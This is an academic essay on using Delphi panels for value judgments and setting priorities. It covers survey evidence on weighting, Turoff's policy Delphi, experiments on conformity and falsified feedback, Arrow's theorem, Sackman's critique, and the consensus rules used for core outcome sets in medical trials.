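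Much larger surveys from the same years produced clearer evidence about the form of the model. Frank Andrews, whose doubts about importance ratings Hornback's team had reported, published the results with Stephen Withey in *Social Indicators of Well-Being* (1976). They asked national samples of American adults how they felt about many parts of their lives and about life as a whole, on a seven-point scale from "delighted" to "terrible". Adding up the ratings of the parts predicted the overall rating about as well as more complicated combinations, including ones in which the effect of one part could depend on another. Weighting each part by how important the person said it was did not improve the prediction either.

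The first finding supports the additive form of the weighted sum, at least as a description of how people evaluate their lives. The second looks damaging to Dalkey's whole project, because if importance weights don't help predict well-being, there seems little reason to assemble a panel and run several rounds to obtain them.

There is a mathematical reason why the weights make so little difference here. Take *k* ratings with equal variance, an average correlation of *ρ* between them, the same for every pair, and weights that add up to 1. If *Q* is the sum of the squared weights, the correlation between the weighted sum and a plain average is

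√[ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) / (*k*(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*Q*)) ].

For the student's weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, *Q* is 0.38. People who are satisfied with one part of life tend to be satisfied with others, so suppose *ρ* is 0.3. The correlation between the weighted and unweighted scores is then 0.97. The two scores put people in almost the same order, so even if the weights were exactly right, it would be hard to tell from a survey which score predicts life satisfaction better.

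Choices between options are different, because the options people seriously consider usually involve a trade-off. In the example, law paid better than teaching but left less free time and did less good, so the weights determined which career scored higher. If *ρ* is −0.4 across the options, the correlation between the weighted and unweighted scores falls to 0.71. Andrews and Withey's result therefore lets researchers skip the importance ratings when they measure how satisfied a population is, but a transport department choosing between a faster road and a quieter neighbourhood still needs them. An error in the weights is also most likely to change the decision in a choice like this.

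## The dispute over Delphi and normative questions, 1969 to the present

Organisers can ask a Delphi panel what people value now, what they will value in twenty years, or what they ought to value. Surveys can check the answers to the first question now and to the second in twenty years, but they cannot settle the third, which is normative. The dispute over Delphi has mostly concerned this third question.

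Nicholas Rescher addressed the subject in *Delphi and Values* (1969), a 19-page RAND paper. He had already considered how values might change in *Value-Considerations in Public Policy Issues of the Year 2000* (1967). There he started from a list of "Values and Rights" by a commission of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, and noted that it emphasised social values and virtues of ability but left out aesthetics and the traditional virtues of character. Such omissions matter even for factual questions. A panel that rated only the listed items might correctly forecast how much people in 2000 would admire competence but never consider whether they would still admire honesty. A correct forecast also leaves the normative question open. If a panel predicts that people will care less about privacy, a government could take that as a reason to stop protecting it or to protect it more.

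### Consensus and opposing positions

Dalkey and Rourke had counted convergence among their three signs that Delphi suits value judgments. Ian Mitroff and Murray Turoff doubted that organisers should seek consensus on such questions. In a chapter of the 1975 collection on Delphi, they asked what is supposed to guarantee that a method's answers are right. The original Delphi relies on agreement among experts, an idea they traced to John Locke's empiricism, in which a statement counts as fact once enough observers accept it. They thought this worked for well-structured problems, where the experts already agree on what the problem is. On other problems, the judgments that survive several rounds may be compromises, and agreement may suppress a debate that the organisers need.

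They concluded that consensus-seeking Delphi may suit technological forecasting but may be "somewhat inappropriate" for formulating policies and objectives, planning strategy and allocating resources. Those uses include much of what Dalkey wanted to do, including his plan for dividing a research budget. Dalkey's panels wrote their own lists before rating anything, so he did not exclude alternatives entirely. But a list of things that matter doesn't set out opposing positions, since two people can both list "security" and disagree about whether a larger police force would provide it.

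Mitroff and Turoff overstated the contrast with forecasting. Dalkey's own experiments had shown that groups can agree on a wrong number, so agreement doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast either. The more important difference is that a forecast, unlike a value judgment, can eventually be checked against events.

Turoff had already introduced an alternative, the policy Delphi, in 1969. In his chapter of the collection, he wrote that a policy issue has no experts, "only informed advocates and referees". The participants' job is to give a decision-maker all the options and the best case for and against each one, not to make the decision. Some sponsors ask for a design that makes consensus unlikely.

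Between ten and fifty people take part, chosen to represent the opposing interests. They define the issue, list the options, state their initial positions, explain why they disagree, evaluate one another's reasons and then reconsider the options. This would take five rounds, but most organisers cut it to three or four by drafting the obvious issues and options themselves. Participants rate each option for desirability and feasibility. They rate each supporting argument both for importance and for their confidence that it is true, because someone may think an argument false but still important if many others believe it. The scales have four points, none of them neutral, but participants may always answer "no judgment".

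The US Office of Emergency Preparedness and RAND ran an early example on civil defence in 1970. Participants received about seventy items, circled "should" or "should not" where the wording offered a choice, and wrote the strongest arguments they could for the various sides. They produced about eight times as much material as they had been given. Turoff noticed that people with strong views often spent the second round correcting what they took to be their opponents' ignorance. They began to argue carefully only in the third, after learning that the other side also thought it had good points. Sometimes a panel moved from agreement to disagreement because its members realised the issue was harder than they had thought. Turoff regarded this as education, but it would have counted against the procedure on Dalkey and Rourke's measure of convergence.

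Organisers of a policy Delphi avoid inferring that a value is right from people's agreement on it. But the method doesn't produce the weights Dalkey needed to compare a bus line with a clinic, and it still relies on averages. Organisers sort the arguments by average importance, so a small minority's best argument can end up at the bottom of the list. Turoff recommended a measure of polarisation, devised by the planner J. B. Schneider, that helps with this problem. Organisers take the average rating in each subgroup and add up the differences between every pair of averages. If business owners rate an option 1, residents 2 and commuters 4, the differences are 1, 2 and 3, and the score is 6. Organisers can compare individuals in the same way if they don't know the subgroups.

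### Pressure to conform

Norman Mulgrave and Alex Ducanis provided some evidence on whether people converge because they have learned something or because they want to fit in. They gave 98 graduate students, most of them school teachers, a test of dogmatism and then three rounds of questions. Ten were almanac questions, ten were about schools, and eighteen asked what values in the United States would be in 1980 and what they should be. On what the values should be, the experimenters counted every student as a fully qualified expert. Between rounds, the students saw their own previous answers, the group's median and its interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers.

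The study compared the 27 percent of students with the highest dogmatism scores to the 27 percent with the lowest, about 26 people in each group. The table gives the percentage who changed their answers in round two.

| Type of question | High dogmatism, inside the range | High dogmatism, outside the range | Low dogmatism, inside the range | Low dogmatism, outside the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
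| Almanac | 29.5 | 76.2 | 13.6 | 63.1 |
| Schools | 20.3 | 64.7 | 6.1 | 54.0 |
| What values will be | 13.4 | 74.8 | 4.5 | 50.8 |
| What values should be | 12.8 | 71.9 | 7.2 | 59.3 |

Students whose answers fell outside the range changed their value judgments almost as often as their guesses on almanac questions. Yet differing from the median is weaker evidence of a mistake about values than about facts, and the feedback contained no arguments.

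Dogmatic students changed their answers more than others did, although Mulgrave and Ducanis had predicted they would change them less. The experimenters suggested that dogmatic people look for an authority and had found one in the median. The result fits conformity better than learning, since it is hard to see why dogmatic people would learn more from a median than others do.

However, the experiment had no group that answered again without feedback. People with extreme answers may be more likely to revise them even without feedback, because some of those answers were careless. The percentages also include changes in any direction. The significance test seems to treat every change as independent, although the same people made many of them, so the difference between the two groups is less certain than the reported 0.01 level suggests.

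In their planning study, Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer tested the influence of feedback more directly by falsifying it. Members of a transport planning class considered a proposed two-mile link between a city centre and its northern suburbs. They submitted 77 objectives, which the organisers grouped into nine goals, and 21 participants then rated the importance of each goal on a nine-point scale over four rounds. After the first round, the organisers replaced the real distribution of ratings for the goal of keeping construction and operating costs low with an invented one that had a much lower average.

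Some participants moved towards the false average. They then saw the real second-round ratings, and by the third round the distribution had mostly recovered, although it stayed slightly lower than at the start. The goal's average fell from 6.14 in round one to 5.86 in round four. A fall that small could be chance, but this was the only one of the nine goals whose average fell.

The organisers had invented the false feedback, so it couldn't have taught participants what their classmates really thought. The participants didn't know this, and may have reasonably taken account of what they believed was the class's opinion. Either way, whoever controls the summary can shift people's stated values, at least for a round.

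Some of the agreement also seemed shallow. Participants whose final ratings were near the most common one were less satisfied with the process and reported getting less out of the feedback. Scheibe and colleagues couldn't tell which caused which, but they worried that people might "capitulate, but only on paper" and later return to their original views. The speed of the exercise may have made this worse. The first three rounds took place in a single two-hour session, which left little time for written reasons, so participants mostly saw charts.

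They proposed testing whether the distribution of ratings had stopped changing, rather than whether the participants agreed. Organisers count how many people chose each rating in two successive rounds, add up the differences and halve the total, since a person who moves from 6 to 7 changes both counts. For the goal of safe operation, the differences between rounds one and two added up to 12, which makes 6 net changes among 21 people, or 28.6 percent. Between rounds two and three, the figure was 9.5 percent.

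Scheibe and colleagues treated a goal's ratings as stable when the change was below 15 percent, because about that share of the people already at the most common rating still moved away from it between rounds. By this standard, eight of the nine goals were stable by round three. The exception was designing the link to blend in visually with its surroundings, where the change rose from 24 to 33 percent.

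The threshold is rough for a panel of this size. Among 21 people, three net changes come to 14.3 percent and four come to 19 percent. Three of the goals passed at 14 percent, so one more net change would have made any of them unstable. The measure also shows no change if one participant goes from 3 to 7 and another from 7 to 3. But it lets organisers stop when half the panel is settled at 2 and the other half at 8, and report two camps. An organiser who insists on consensus would have to keep going until one side gave way. Stability doesn't rule out conformity, since people can settle on a rating they adopted under pressure.

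### What an average assumes

Even if nobody feels pressured, combining ratings requires an assumption about what the numbers mean. Suppose three residents rate how important buses, parks and a library should be to their town, from 0 to 10.

| Resident | Buses | Parks | Library |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| **Average** | **6.3** | **5.3** | **3.7** |
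| **Median** | **5** | **6** | **5** |

Buses have the highest average and parks have the highest median. Buses come first on the average only because A used the whole scale while B and C stayed near the middle. If A had ranked the three in the same order but rated them 6, 5 and 4, every average and every median would have been 5. We can't tell from the ratings whether A feels more strongly than the others or just likes extreme numbers.

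Rankings avoid the problem by ignoring strength of feeling, but they may produce no winner. In this example, two of the three residents prefer buses to parks, two prefer parks to the library, and two prefer the library to buses. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The group must prefer one option to another if everyone does, its ranking of two options must depend only on how the members rank those two, and no single member may dictate the result.

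Delphi's ratings are cardinal, meaning that the distances between them are supposed to be meaningful, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to them directly. An average can meet all three conditions because it uses the strengths of feeling that rankings leave out. But this requires one person's 10 to mean the same as another's. If each person's scale can be stretched or shifted separately without changing what the ratings mean, as A's can, then once again no method can meet all three conditions. Giving everyone 100 points to divide fixes the total, which limits how much anyone can gain by using large numbers, but it also assumes that everyone cares equally about the whole list.

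Even if panellists were estimating a correct weight, as Dalkey hoped, they would still need a common scale. Of two people who agree exactly on how much parks matter, one might write 6 and the other 9.

Even on a common scale, an average can hide a conflict. If four residents rate a new road at 9 and four rate it at 1, the average and the median are both 5, the same as if all eight had been indifferent, so a council that saw only the 5 would not know that the residents disagreed.

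Dalkey mentioned Arrow briefly in a chapter on group estimation. Dalkey had proved his own impossibility theorem for probabilities, which showed that the only way to combine several people's estimates that always obeys the laws of probability is to copy one person's. He wasn't very troubled by this, observing that mathematicians accept zero as a number but don't divide by it, and that organisers could likewise use group probabilities while avoiding calculations that lead to contradictions.

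This is sensible advice, but for values the risky calculations include the ones planners most want to do. Suppose one panellist cares only about health, and gives plan X 6 and plan Y 5 for health, but X 0 and Y 10 for income. Another cares only about income, and gives X 6 and Y 5 for income, but X 0 and Y 10 for health. Both prefer X. If the organisers average the panellists' weights and ratings separately, then multiply them, Y wins by 7.5 to 3. If they calculate each person's score before averaging, X wins by 6 to 5.

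The choice of rating method also matters more than Linstone and Turoff suggested. They summarised the transport study as finding essentially the same scale from three methods, but Scheibe and colleagues themselves wrote that the scales differed somewhat and that the comparison was "not especially encouraging". Scheibe and colleagues cautiously accepted simple ratings as an approximation. That may be good enough to separate the top goal from the bottom one, but a planner who multiplies the weights by other numbers relies on the exact distances between goals on the scale.

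### Sackman's attack

The broadest criticism came from within RAND, in Harold Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and compared the usual procedure with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments, including those of the American Psychological Association. He found vague questions, snap judgments on complex issues, poor definitions of "expert" and what he called "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He also complained that there was almost no critical literature on the method despite hundreds of studies. He concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated "in principle and probably in practice". He recommended that institutions stop using it until experiments had established its principles, and turn instead to social scientists trained in psychological measurement.

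Sackman mentioned Dalkey's quality-of-life book as an example of how far Delphi had spread, but his criticisms don't all apply to value judgments. He reported that experts' opinions were in many cases indistinguishable from laymen's. That is a problem for forecasts that people paid experts to make, but much less of one for judgments about what makes life good. The charge of unreliability also fits poorly with Dalkey and Rourke's finding that different groups' ratings correlated highly. The charge about group suggestion is stronger, and the false feedback in the transport study gives it some support.

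Sackman's demand that researchers compare Delphi's results with independent, objective criteria is harder to assess. A better questionnaire and a proper sample would improve an estimate of what Americans value, but they wouldn't provide an objective criterion for what Americans ought to value. By this standard, his preferred methods would also be unvalidated on normative questions. He acknowledged that he hadn't systematically compared Delphi with its competitors, and that he had suggested, not proved, his conclusion about most applied studies.

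In the 1975 collection, Mitroff and Turoff answered this kind of criticism, though they did not address Sackman by name. They argued that people who call Delphi unscientific usually assume that a science must consist of formal models and laws, a mistake they thought had also held back the social sciences. This may be a fair reply to some critics, but Sackman wanted evidence that the method worked, which a researcher can provide without a formal model.

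Linstone and Turoff made a better point in their introduction, that several common complaints, such as the difficulty of choosing good participants and the possibility of dishonest organisers, apply equally to committees and study groups. They accepted that many Delphi studies had failed, and blamed some of the failures on organisers who imposed their own views or ignored disagreement until the dissenters dropped out. They also conceded that, apart from some of Dalkey's work at RAND, most evaluations had been by-products of applied studies, and hoped that experimental psychologists would take more interest. They therefore largely agreed with Sackman about the lack of testing, but disagreed with him about whether people should keep using the method in the meantime.

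### Delphi as a way of setting priorities

People continued to use Delphi. In 2011, Linstone and Turoff looked back on the method, focusing on its changing roles. They expected the internet to bring more participation in community planning.

Medical researchers now regularly use Delphi to decide which outcomes every trial of treatments for a particular condition should measure, which is a partly normative question. Patients and clinicians rate possible outcomes, such as pain, fatigue or survival, from 1 to 9. A common rule is to include an outcome if at least 70 percent of the panel rate it 7 or higher and fewer than 15 percent rate it 3 or lower.

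The second half of that rule catches splits in the panel that a median can hide. If 75 percent of a panel rate an outcome at 8 and 25 percent rate it at 2, the median is 8, but the outcome fails. The result still depends on who is on the panel. Suppose there are 80 clinicians and 20 patients, and every patient rates fatigue at 9 but only 10 of the clinicians rate it 7 or higher. Fatigue then fails because only 30 percent of the panel rated it 7 or higher, even though the patients were unanimous. Applying the rule to patients and clinicians separately would reveal the disagreement, but the researchers would still have to decide whose priorities should prevail.
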